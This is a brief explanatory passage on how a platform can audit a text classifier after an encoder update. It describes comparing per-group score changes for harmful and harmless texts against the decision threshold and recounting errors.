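After an encoder update, a platform can embed the same labelled texts with the old and new versions and calculate how much each text's score changes. It can then compare the average change for each group, separately for harmful and harmless texts, to see whether the update has moved one group's scores towards the threshold. The platform should then recount the errors, even if average confidence has not changed.
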